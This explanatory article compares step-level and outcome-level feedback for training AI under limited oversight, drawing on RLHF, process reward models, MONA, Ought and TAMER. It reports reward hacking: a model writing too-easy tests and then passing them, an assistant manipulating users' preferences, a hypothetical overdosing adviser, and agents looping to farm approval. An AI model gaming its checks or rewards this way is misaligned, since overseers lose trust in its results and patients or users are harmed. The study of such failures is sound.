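# Feedback on actions versus feedback on outcomes when overseers cannot judge correctness

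## What is the difference between feedback on actions and feedback on outcomes?

Machine-learning systems that act or advise over many steps learn from the judgements of an overseer, which may be a person, a group or a model. In action feedback, the overseer judges a single step without waiting for the outcome. In outcome feedback, the overseer judges the final result, and the feedback carries no information about the separate steps. Action feedback needs an overseer who can recognise a good step, while outcome feedback needs one who can recognise a good result, so the choice between them matters most where correctness is hard to judge.

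An AI might advise a doctor on a patient with type 2 diabetes over twelve monthly visits. At each visit, the AI receives the latest blood-sugar readings and the list of current drugs, and recommends a change of dose, a second drug or no change. Under action feedback, a specialist reads each recommendation on the day and marks it good or bad. Under outcome feedback, someone measures the patient's blood sugar and looks for complications after a year, then gives only one score, for the whole course of treatment. The two kinds of feedback can disagree, because a patient may end the year worse after twelve sensible recommendations that the specialist approved, or do well despite poor advice.

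Diabetes is a natural example because, according to *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, patients need a sequence of treatments, each treatment's effect may be delayed, and the number of possible sequences is enormous. Researchers have scored medical AI on both actions and outcomes. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), patient actors played each case through three text-chat visits about two days apart, once with the AI system AMIE and once with a primary care physician, and specialists and actors rated both after every visit. In *ResidencyRL* (2026), an agent trained in simulated clinics scored 89.3%, 89.3% and 89.1% on the three visits of a related test, compared with 85.0%, 85.3% and 83.7% for the Gemini 3.5 Flash model it started from. Because the patients were actors or simulations, these scores don't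 include long-term health outcomes. At the other extreme, most of the sepsis and diabetes studies that *Smart Imitator* reviews used the patient's death as the training signal. Death is unambiguous, but in diabetes it happens so rarely and so late that it gives a model very little to learn from.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods in which a system makes a sequence of decisions, receives scores and adjusts. Murphy (2024) sets out the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*, and they fit the diabetes case easily. The state $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, here the patient's readings, history and current drugs. The action $a_t$ is the recommendation. The policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state, and training changes this rule. The reward $r_t$ is the numerical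 score for that step. A trajectory is the full run of states and actions, here the year of treatment. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* uses the same mapping for long-term drug therapy, with drug levels and biomarkers as the state, and dose size and the time between infusions as the actions.

Rewards may come at every step or only at the end. The learner aims for a high total from the present step onwards, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later:

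$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 1$, a good result in a year counts as much as one today. With $\gamma = 0.95$ per visit, a reward of 1 at the twelfth visit is worth 0.57 at the first. With $\gamma = 0$, nothing after the present step counts, so the training is myopic.

The value of a state is the average total that the policy collects from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

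The advantage of an action is how much it beats the policy's average in that state, if the policy takes over again afterwards:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid s_t = s,\, a_t = a\right] - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the only reward is 1 if a patient's diabetes is under control at twelve months, and $\gamma = 1$. The value of a state is then the probability of that outcome. If 60% of patients in some state reach it under the current policy, and 70% would if they got a second drug at this visit, the advantage of adding the drug is 0.10. Both percentages depend on the policy as well as on the patient. A drug that needs close monitoring can have a negative advantage under a policy that doesn't order the blood tests, even if every specialist would prescribe it.

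Many training methods for language models use what Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as one general update:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; w_t \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the derivative gives the direction to change them that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the weight $w_t$ is a score for the action. If $w_t$ is the total reward of the trajectory, a successful year makes all twelve recommendations more likely, including the poor ones. If $w_t$ is the advantage, each recommendation becomes more or less likely depending on its own advantage.

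### Reward models and reward hacking

In chess the rules supply the reward. No rule says which of two explanations of a drug's side effects is better, so developers ask people, and because people cannot score millions of training samples, they train a reward model to predict the overseer's judgements and use it in the overseer's place. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of the idea. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between replies to the same prompt and fit a reward model $r$ to them, usually on the assumption that

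$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the replies, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 points means that about 88% of raters should prefer the first reply. Finally an RL algorithm changes the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for drifting far from the model it started as. The penalty is there because the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want.

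Optimising a proxy hard enough tends to expose the difference between the proxy and the real goal. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term reward hacking for an agent that gets a high reward in a way its designer would reject if they understood it. A chatbot that agrees with its users because raters like agreement does this within a single reply. Other hacks take several steps, at least two of which are useless without each other. In one of the paper's experiments, a model first wrote tests that were correct but far too easy, then collected reward for code that passed them. If the diabetes adviser is scored only on average blood sugar at twelve months, it could push doses so high that the average looks excellent while the patient suffers dangerous lows. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* lists tolerability, ease of compliance, cost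 and quality of life among the things that a reward based on survival leaves out.

For language models that reason in writing, action feedback is called process supervision and outcome feedback is called outcome supervision. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines the first as feedback on each step of the reasoning and the second as feedback on the final result. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback on grade-school word problems. The outcome reward model (ORM) learned from labels that marked every step of a solution "correct" if the final answer matched the answer key. For the process reward model (PRM), human annotators found the first major mistake in each solution. All steps before the mistake counted as correct, and everything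 from there on counted as incorrect.

The two kinds of label can disagree, as one of their problems shows. A man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and answered 12. Because the answer is right, outcome feedback labels every step "correct", but an annotator who reads the steps would mark the second sentence as an error.

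### Two distinctions that often run together

The mask problem involves two differences. Labels can apply to each step or to the whole trajectory, and they can come from somebody's judgement of the work itself or from what followed from the work. All four combinations exist, but people merge the two differences because the familiar cases differ in both ways. Human marks on reasoning steps are judgements of each step, while answer keys give one label for the whole trajectory based on its result.

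| | Judgement of the work itself | What followed from the work |
|---|---|---|
| **One label per step** | A specialist marks each visit's advice on the day. An annotator marks each line of a solution. | Researchers compare patients' later health after each kind of advice. A program completes a solution many times from each line and counts the right answers. |
| **One label per trajectory** | A panel grades a year of case notes without seeing how the patient fared. A rater picks the better of two replies. | A clinic measures the patient's state at twelve months. A program compares the final answer with the key. |

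Action feedback in the strict sense is the top left cell, and outcome feedback the bottom right.

Authors differ over which distinction they mean by "process" and "outcome". *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses the terms for how finely rewards are recorded. Process data record a reward after each action, $(s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, r_H)$, while outcome data record only the sum, $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H, R)$ with $R = \sum_h r_h$. The underlying rewards are the same, and the definition doesn't specify who or what produced them. This difference in granularity is a matter of degree. Under the formal definition in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), an outcome reward model is a process reward model that treats the whole text as one step.

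Other authors care mainly about the source. Ought, a research organisation that argued for process-based systems, gives the example of an AI that advises on business decisions. Its designers can train it towards decisions that look good in hindsight, once the returns are known, or towards decisions that look good to a supervisor in foresight. A judgement counts as hindsight if the overseer has already seen consequences, real or simulated, and as foresight otherwise. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* examines a version of the idea defined by the source, in which no training signal may come from consequences in the real world. Under this version, the AI may think unobserved for five hours and then propose to send an email. This still counts as process-based if the AI had no internet access or contact with people during those hours and the auditor scores the proposal without carrying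 it out. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of constructing an approval score for a single action, ranging from the overseer's own forecast to playing out the whole trajectory in the real environment and computing what ordinary RL would have computed. All six score a single action, so the grain stays the same while the source changes, which seems to confirm that the two distinctions are independent.

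RLHF is easy to misclassify because it is outcome feedback in one sense and action feedback in another. Jia and colleagues class it as outcome supervision, which is right in the sense that the rater gives one verdict on a whole reply rather than on each step. But a rater who compares two replies to a medical question does so without learning what happened to the patient, so with respect to the patient's health, the rater is judging an action by its expected results.

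The term "process reward model" (PRM) is the one used most inconsistently. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reserves it for a model that evaluates whether the current step is correct, and uses "value model" for one that predicts whether the solution will succeed. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also defines PRMs by step correctness, but acknowledges that others use the term for something like a value function. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses it in that other sense, defining the quality of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and the solution so far.

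These readings can disagree about the same step. If a solution goes wrong in its second step and the third follows soundly from the second, the third step is correct when judged alone. Under the labelling rule of Uesato and colleagues, it is incorrect because a mistake came before it. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a solution with the same pattern a PRM score of 1 and an optimal value of 0, assuming that the mistake rules out a correct final answer. Even human annotators do not always judge a step in isolation. The instructions from Uesato and colleagues counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it, and the second test depends on what can happen after the step. Calling a model a PRM therefore establishes that it scores individual steps, but not where those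 scores come from.

Separating the grain of feedback from its source matters in practice because grain affects how easily a learner can tell which step deserved the credit, while source determines what the overseer has to know and what a learner could gain by tampering with results.

### Four ways of being unable to judge

"The overseer cannot judge correctness" can mean four things, and a method that copes with one of them may be useless against another.

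The result may not be known yet. Complications of diabetes take years to appear, and Ought says outcome data for long-range forecasts and policy decisions ranges from expensive to impossible to collect. The overseer would recognise a good result but has to wait for it. The usual remedy is a proxy outcome that can be measured early, such as blood sugar at three months. Proxies can mislead because, according to the review of clinical applications, short-term reward can directly contradict long-term reward.

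Waiting for the outcome does not help when the overseer cannot check it. A client who commissions a survey of two hundred scientific papers still cannot tell, after reading it, whether its conclusion is right. Uesato and colleagues give a harder example, in which an assistant gradually shifts its users' preferences towards things that are easier to provide. Satisfaction scores would rise, and the researchers ask how anyone would determine that the assistant had influenced its users.

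Sometimes an overseer can judge an outcome but not the actions that led to it. Outcome feedback works well for computer chip design because designers can measure a finished chip's power consumption and area, but Uesato and colleagues point out that process feedback would require detailed expert knowledge of chip layout. A family doctor who reads an AI's proposal for an unusual drug combination may be in the same position, unable to tell whether the doses are safe together, though a pharmacologist could. In both cases the knowledge exists, and a better-qualified overseer or better tools could supply it.

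Even experts may be unable to judge a step when they cannot foresee its consequences. In the second game of its match against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which baffled top players and looked like a blunder. They could see that the move was legal but not where it would lead, and its brilliance became clear only after the game. Similarly, a medical treatment may bring no benefit at first but prove useful later in combination with another drug. Farquhar and colleagues observe that Move 37 could be trusted because Go has a perfectly specified reward. When the reward may be wrong, a baffling step with a high score could be either a discovery or a reward hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

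## What must an overseer know to give each kind of feedback?

An overseer giving action feedback must know the best action in every state the learner reaches, while one giving outcome feedback only has to recognise a good end state and need not know how to reach it. For example, a patient who cannot tell one diabetes drug from another can still say whether their eyesight has got worse. But outcome feedback also requires enough results to separate the effect of an action from luck, and a measure that the learner cannot raise without improving the result that matters.

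The specialist who marks the diabetes adviser's recommendations needs only to rank them if the adviser always takes the action with the highest mark, since it then makes no difference whether the runner-up scored 8 out of 10 or 2. However, the ranking must account for later effects. Under myopic training, a specialist who prefers whatever lowers blood sugar fastest this month will produce an adviser that does the same at all twelve visits. The ranking must also be right in the states that the adviser actually visits, which change during training. If the adviser starts to recommend unusual drug combinations, the specialist will have to judge patients who are already taking them, and these are the patients the specialist has least experience with. A specialist who is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, has only a 54% chance of being right at all twelve visits, though some mistakes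 would be harmless and later visits could correct others.

According to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a learner under outcome supervision can tell whether a step was correct only if correct and incorrect versions of it lead to different distributions of results. Step labels provide this information directly, but they take a lot of work to produce, because a human expert has to evaluate every step of every trajectory or a formal verifier has to check every inference.

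| | Action feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer must know | Which action is best, allowing for its later effects | Which end state is best |
| Where that knowledge must hold | In every state the learner visits, including unfamiliar ones | In every end state the learner can bring about |
| What the overseer can do without | The final result | Any understanding of why an action works |
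| Data needed | A judgement of each step, or several if judgements are noisy | Enough complete trajectories to separate an action's effect from chance |
| What a capable learner can exploit | Steps that look better than they are | Results that score better than they are |

As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for the rest. They also think process feedback removes a motive for tampering. If users rate each of an assistant's actions separately, the assistant gains nothing by making the users easier to please next month, because their satisfaction then does not count towards today's rating. It might still change their preferences by accident, but training would not reward it for doing so.

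This protection covers tampering with later results, but it does not stop a learner from choosing steps that only look good to the judge. That risk grows when a reward model replaces the overseer. *VeriGate* (2026) says that outcome rewards are hard to hack when the verifier is trustworthy, whereas process reward models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking.

### More labels cure noise but not shared error

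Suppose that treatment A helps 60% of patients with some disease and treatment B helps 50%. An overseer who knows nothing about the disease can discover this by giving each treatment to a group of patients and counting recoveries. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the treatments are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. Because the formula squares the gap between the treatments, halving the gap from 10 points to 5 would require about four times as many patients. Questions about sample size are harder for longer sequences of decisions, and Jia and colleagues treat them mathematically.

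Action feedback could settle the matter much faster. Suppose that fifteen overseers each say which treatment is better, and that each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The majority picks A whenever at least eight of them do:

$$P(\text{majority picks A}) = \sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{15-k} \approx 0.996$$

Fifteen overseers' opinions therefore do better than a trial with 770 patients. The comparison is slightly unfair, because only the trial has to pass a significance test. Without that test, researchers who chose the treatment with more recoveries would still need about 340 patients per group to be right 99.6% of the time. The panel needs so few opinions because the overseers already know a good deal about the disease.

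Now suppose that all the overseers learned from the same outdated textbook, which favours B, so that each is right only 40% of the time. Adding overseers then makes the panel more likely to be wrong, since the majority picks A about 21% of the time with fifteen overseers and about 2% with 101.

In practice nobody knows whether the overseers share a mistake. If there is a 10% chance that they do, fifteen overseers pick A about 92% of the time and 101 overseers pick it about 90% of the time, so the larger panel is slightly worse. Agreement among the overseers doesn't show whether they share a mistake either. If the textbook misled them so badly that each was right only 20% of the time, they would favor B as strongly as a panel without the shared mistake favors A.

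Outcome feedback can fail in the same way. Suppose the researchers use a symptom score after two weeks instead of waiting for recovery, and B relieves symptoms without curing as many people. The score improves in 60% of patients on B and 50% of patients on A. A trial with 385 patients per group now has an 80% chance of showing that B is significantly better, and with 1,000 per group the chance is over 99%. Every measurement may be accurate, so more data on the same score would not expose the problem. Proxy outcomes have misled researchers in real trials in this way.

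More labels help when errors are independent, because they tend to cancel out, but not when the errors all point in the same direction, whether the labels are opinions or measurements. A reward model fitted to such labels learns the shared error. Comparing the two kinds of feedback can reveal a shared error only if the two have different causes. If doctors came to prefer B because they saw symptoms improve within two weeks, the panel and the symptom score would agree on the wrong answer.

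### How employers choose what to monitor

Employers faced this choice long before machine learning. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that an organisation can monitor only two things, its employees' behaviour and the results of that behaviour. Which it can use depends on whether it understands how the work produces results and whether it can measure those results.

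| | The way of working is understood | The way of working is not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is measurable** | Monitor behaviour or output (the Apollo moon programme) | Monitor output (a fashion boutique) |
| **Output is hard to measure** | Monitor behaviour (a tin-can plant) | Monitor neither; rely on selection and shared values (a research laboratory) |

Managers of a tin-can plant understand the process so well that they can tell the cans are being made properly without looking at them, as long as every worker and machine follows the right steps. The owner of a fashion boutique cannot write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins, stock turnover and markdowns on leftover dresses. The Apollo programme could have monitored either steps or results, since engineers could specify every step and anyone could see whether the capsule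 came back. Because a single failure would have been so serious, hundreds of ground controllers monitored the steps.

In a corporate research laboratory, nobody can write down rules that lead to a breakthrough, and a discovery's value may take ten, twenty or even fifty years to become clear. Ouchi thought that such organisations instead choose people who already hold the right values, and reinforce those values through rituals such as seminars and journal publication. He thought hospitals were in a similar position. Doctors' performance is hard to assess, so their long training instils values as well as skills. This kind of control requires trust in the person's aims, and an overseer training an AI system may have no grounds for that trust.

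Ouchi's fieldwork suggests why monitoring output is attractive where it is possible. At a parts distributor he studied, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouse employed about 1,400. The buyers asked for competing bids and did not have to judge whether a supplier's factory was efficient, whereas the warehouse foremen watched people work. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because much of the warehouse staff was there to move goods, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the purchasing department (3 of 22) than of the warehouse (about 150 of 1,400). Still, the case illustrates how little a buyer needs to know about a factory if competing bids reveal a fair price and the buyer can inspect what arrives.

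The boutique example suggests that employers who don't know what their workers should be doing will pay for results. Prendergast (2002) used this idea in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* to explain why the evidence didn't fit standard economic theory. The theory held that performance pay should be rarer in uncertain settings, because it exposes workers to bad luck and they want compensation for the risk. Of eleven studies of executives, three found the predicted relationship, three found the opposite and five found neither. All three studies of sharecroppers found the opposite.

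Prendergast's explanation starts with a construction company that has long experience in Canada and almost none in Armenia. In Canada, headquarters knows how to run a project, so it makes most of the decisions, checks that the local manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters doesn't know what the manager should do, so it lets the manager decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

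The simplest version of the model has two possible tasks that look identical to the employer. Their payoffs vary independently around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$, and only the worker knows which is higher this time. If the employer assigns a task and monitors effort, the expected payoff is the average. If the worker chooses and earns a share of the output, the worker picks the better task, which is worth $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about $0.56\sigma$, more than the average. Ignoring a small term for the worker's own preferences, paying for output is the better choice when

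$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} > m_y - m_e$$

where $m_y$ is the cost of monitoring output and $m_e$ the cost of monitoring effort. If $\sigma$ is $100,000, the worker's private knowledge is worth about $56,000 per project, and the employer should pay for output unless monitoring it costs at least that much more than monitoring effort. If $\sigma$ is $10,000, the knowledge is worth only $5,600. With three tasks instead of two, the gain rises to about $0.85\sigma$, so complex jobs favour paying for results.

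The evidence for this account is suggestive but indirect. Prendergast lists eight studies of franchising, in which the person who runs an outlet has a large stake in its profits. All eight found that companies franchise more often where direct monitoring is expensive, for example because the outlet is far from headquarters. These studies show that employers substitute one kind of monitoring for the other, but not that ignorance is the reason, since managers at a distant headquarters may know how to run the outlet. A 1971 study by Rao of farming in Andhra Pradesh, which Prendergast also cites, gives more direct evidence. Tobacco was a riskier crop than rice, yet tobacco farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and keep the whole harvest. Rao's explanation was that tobacco farmers had more decisions to make, because land suitable for rice was rarely good for anything else.

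Prendergast's argument holds only if the measure of output is reliable. The manager in Armenia might doctor the accounts to keep a failing project going. If unfamiliar accounting rules make this easier in Armenia than in Canada, the prediction can reverse, and the employer may do better to monitor effort in the more uncertain country. Similarly, a surgeon whose pay depends on mortality rates can turn away the riskiest patients. Colleagues would probably notice this with appendectomies, which follow well-known standards, but might not with experimental surgery.

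When an overseer of a machine-learning system does not know which actions are good, outcome feedback becomes more attractive, but it also becomes harder to notice when the learner is gaming the outcome.

### Supervising steps when results are missing

Under the framework, overseers can monitor only behaviour when nobody can measure results in time. Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought in 2022, used this point to argue for supervising process in general. Outcome data are plentiful for tasks such as holding people's attention or persuading them in a short conversation, but scarce for tasks such as predicting a vaccine's effects over several decades. If developers can train only on outcomes, AI will improve much faster at the first group of tasks than at the second. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worry about reward hacking, because corrupting the measurement may be easier for a sufficiently capable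 system than doing the task.

People often trust a conclusion because of how someone reached it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, although nobody had deployed one before, because they had built it from well-understood modules according to a well-understood plan. Nobody can go back and check the age of the oldest stone tools, so archaeologists infer it from the surrounding layer of sediment, which they date using iron-bearing minerals that record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field.

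Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of an AI system that reviews the literature on whether to take iron supplements. The system would clarify the question, search for papers, and assess whether each one studied similar people, was a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of bias. It would then discard the papers that failed and summarise the rest. An overseer could check each step without knowing whether the supplements worked.

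One objection is that this only changes what the overseer must know. The overseer no longer has to know whether iron supplements help, but has to know what makes a study trustworthy. Uesato and colleagues support process feedback in many settings, but accept that it generally requires more human understanding than outcome feedback, as in their example of chip design. They think people would need to understand more, through training, expert help or AI assistance, for process feedback to compete with outcome feedback in general.

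People learned much of what they know about good processes from results. Engineers trust a telescope's modules partly because they have tested similar ones, and researchers prefer randomised trials partly because other methods have misled them. With process supervision, overseers can apply lessons from areas where results are available to areas where they aren't. If no lessons carry over, overseers can judge only whether each step looks reasonable, and those with the same education may all misjudge it in the same way.

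A related objection is that an auditor may lack the context to judge an action. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea, but an auditor can't tell without understanding aerospace engineering, metallurgy and the design so far. The auditor would also have to do more than confirm that the proposal is sensible. Because the AI is rewarded only for how its next step looks, the auditor would have to pick out the one useful proposal from perhaps a million that look similar. In the extreme case, the auditor would have to redo much of the project.

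To judge an action, an overseer may even need to know what the AI itself knows. In another of the essay's examples, an AI designing a laser sensor says it is unsure about the legal limits and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225. Whether this is a good use of money depends on whether the AI really is unsure, which the auditor cannot observe. The auditor can reward only questions that seem likely to help someone in the AI's position, so an AI that already knows the answer could get the same reward.

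Stuhlmüller and Byun propose to deal with an overseer's limited knowledge by breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own. They call this the fundamental problem of building a process-based system. A person who cannot judge a survey of two hundred papers can probably judge whether one of those papers describes a randomised trial. The overseer doesn't have to design the breakdown either, since the system could do that too, under supervision.

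This reply reduces how much any one overseer has to know, but it assumes that each piece is small enough to judge without the rest of the project and that good pieces add up to a good whole. The second assumption could fail in the supplement review. If the list of questions omits the dose, the system could answer every question correctly and still recommend a harmful amount. Someone who knows the whole subject has to notice the missing question. The omission would also be a shared error, since every review that used the list would leave out the dose.

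The aeroplane example bears mainly on the first assumption. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal, in which an AI may think for hours between audits, and explicitly sets aside Stuhlmüller and Byun's version. Its author also warns that the criticism assumes a particular design for future AI and may not apply to language models. Smaller steps would make the auditor's job easier, but the author doubts that an AI limited to little hidden thinking between steps could do much useful work. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how many valuable tasks people can break into pieces that an overseer can judge, which is an empirical question.

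Stuhlmüller and Byun also describe intermediate designs that require less of the overseer. Their business adviser could learn to imitate decisions that people chose before seeing the results, then use a model's prediction of long-term results to choose between options that look about equally good. The overseer would have to rule out bad options but not rank the good ones. A faulty prediction could do only limited damage, because the adviser would be choosing among actions that a person already considered acceptable. However, the adviser would never take an action that looks bad to people but would turn out well.

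## How does an agent learn from approval of single actions?

An agent can learn from approval by predicting the score its overseer would give each available action, then taking the action with the highest predicted score. The agent doesn't plan ahead or need a measure of the final result, so the overseer has to consider each action's later effects when scoring it. If the agent does plan ahead and adds up the approval it expects, it may learn to keep collecting approval forever without finishing the task.

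The best-known method of this kind is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed so that people who cannot program could use it. A trainer watches the agent on a screen and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. At every time step, the agent repeats the same loop:

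1. It adds up the trainer's key presses since the previous step to get a score $h$. If there were none, it goes straight to step 4, because silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away.
2. It divides the credit for $h$ among its recent actions, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.
3. It compares $h$ with the score that its reward model $\hat H$ predicted, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
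4. It takes the action $a$ with the highest predicted score $\hat H(s,a)$ in the current state $s$.

The second step matters when the agent acts faster than people can respond. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that a key press referred to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

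The third step is ordinary regression. Knox and Stone used a linear model, $\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$, where $f$ is a list of numbers describing the state and action and $w$ is a list of weights. With $c_i$ as the credit for recent action $i$, $f_i$ as its description and $\alpha$ as the step size, the update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\Big(h - w \cdot \sum_i c_i f_i\Big)\sum_i c_i f_i$$

If the trainer approves more strongly than the model predicted, the update raises the predicted scores of the recent actions and of actions with similar descriptions.

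The fourth step amounts to a discount factor of zero. The agent doesn't need random exploration, provided the trainer knows what good play looks like. If the trainer keeps disapproving of a bad action, the action's predicted score eventually drops below another's, and the agent tries that one instead. Knox and Stone note that this fails if the trainer doesn't know the value of some actions.

### Quick learning with a low ceiling

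Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, where each action was the final placement of a falling piece. The results come from their third training run, after two for practice. By the third game, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. An earlier reinforcement learner used for comparison cleared 5 lines by its third game and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But methods that searched for a policy over thousands of games eventually did far better, with the best reaching 586,103 lines per game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

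Nineteen other people trained agents on mountain car, in which a car starts in a valley and is too weak to drive straight up the hill. It has to rock back and forth to build momentum, so driving away from the goal is often the right action. Knox and Stone compared the agents with two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well after 3 episodes and the other after 20. On average, the TAMER agents beat the 3-episode version throughout. They beat the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and roughly matched it afterwards, though agents with the five worst trainers fell somewhat behind it. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

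Knox and Stone explicitly assume that the trainer has considered an action's long-term effects before scoring it, and these results depend on that assumption. In mountain car, a trainer who disapproved whenever the car moved away from the goal would teach it to get stuck. When the assumption holds, the agent doesn't have to do the hard part of reinforcement learning, working out which of many earlier actions caused a later result, because the trainer has already done it. *MONA*, which also trains myopically on approval, similarly relies on the overseer's foresight.

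### Why adding up approval can backfire

With a discount factor of zero, an agent can learn from approval what to do in each state, but not the task's goal. A trainer who wants a robot to reach a door has to approve the right move at every junction, and must teach a new route if someone blocks the corridor. Knox and Stone call this micromanagement. With a discount factor near 1, the trainer could in principle approve only the arrival at the door and let the agent find a route, perhaps a better one than the trainer knows.

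Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested whether people's approval could support this kind of planning. Their algorithm, VI-TAMER, learns to predict approval as TAMER does, but then uses a complete map of the environment to calculate how much approval the agent can expect from each state onwards:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]$$

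Here $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. Online participants used this method to train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each participant worked with one of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After exclusions, 42 participants remained. The higher the discount factor, the less often their robots reached the water. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of approval to disapproval than the robots that did.

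The explanation is what Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, a loop in which the approval outweighs the disapproval. Suppose that a trainer gives 1 point for every step towards the goal and ignores steps away from it. An agent standing next to the goal can finish, collect the final score and earn nothing more, because the episode is over. Or it can step back for 0 points, step forward for 1, and repeat. Pacing back and forth like this is worth

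$$\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0$, any approval for reaching the goal is enough. That approval must exceed about 1.4 points with $\gamma = 0.7$, about 4.7 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 50 with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the last case, a trainer whose key is worth 1 point per press would have to press it about 50 times as the robot arrived. With $\gamma = 1$, no finite score would be enough. The agent is hacking its reward even though the trainer has done nothing unreasonable.

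People create such loops because they tend to be generous. In two earlier experiments that Knox and Stone reviewed, 45 of 46 trainers gave more approval than disapproval, and the other gave equal amounts of both. Eight of the Tetris trainers were generous even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game. In the maze, 35 of the 42 learned reward models (83%) contained at least one positive circuit, so those agents would have circled forever if they had maximised total approval with $\gamma = 1$. Half of the trainers who gave mostly disapproval still created a positive circuit.

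The mountain car data are more direct evidence, because the comparison uses the same feedback. Knox and Stone gave the reward models from the 19 original trainers to an agent that planned ahead. With $\gamma = 1$, all 19 produced the worst possible performance, and with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 did. The trainers had trained a myopic agent and might have adapted to a different one, but the maze participants trained the agent they were tested with, and many of them failed too.

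Giving only disapproval would remove the circuits, since the agent would minimize disapproval by ending the episode as soon as possible. This works if reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. If a pit close to the start also ends it, the agent will learn to jump into the pit.

Knox and Stone had more success when they made the task continuing instead. When the robot reached the water, it went back to the start and kept earning approval. In the example above, an agent that keeps completing the route now earns 1 point per step, while one that paces back and forth averages 0.5. How generous the scores are overall also stops mattering, because adding the same amount to every score in a continuing task doesn't change which policy is best. With 107 participants, success rates were similar for all discount factors below 1.

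The agents that planned ahead had also learned more about the task. Of the 19 agents that learned the route with $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 could reach the water from all ten cells off the best path. When Knox and Stone blocked the path, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with none of the agents trained with discount factors below 0.9. This suggests that an agent that plans ahead could find a better policy than its trainer had in mind, though the experiment didn't show one doing so.

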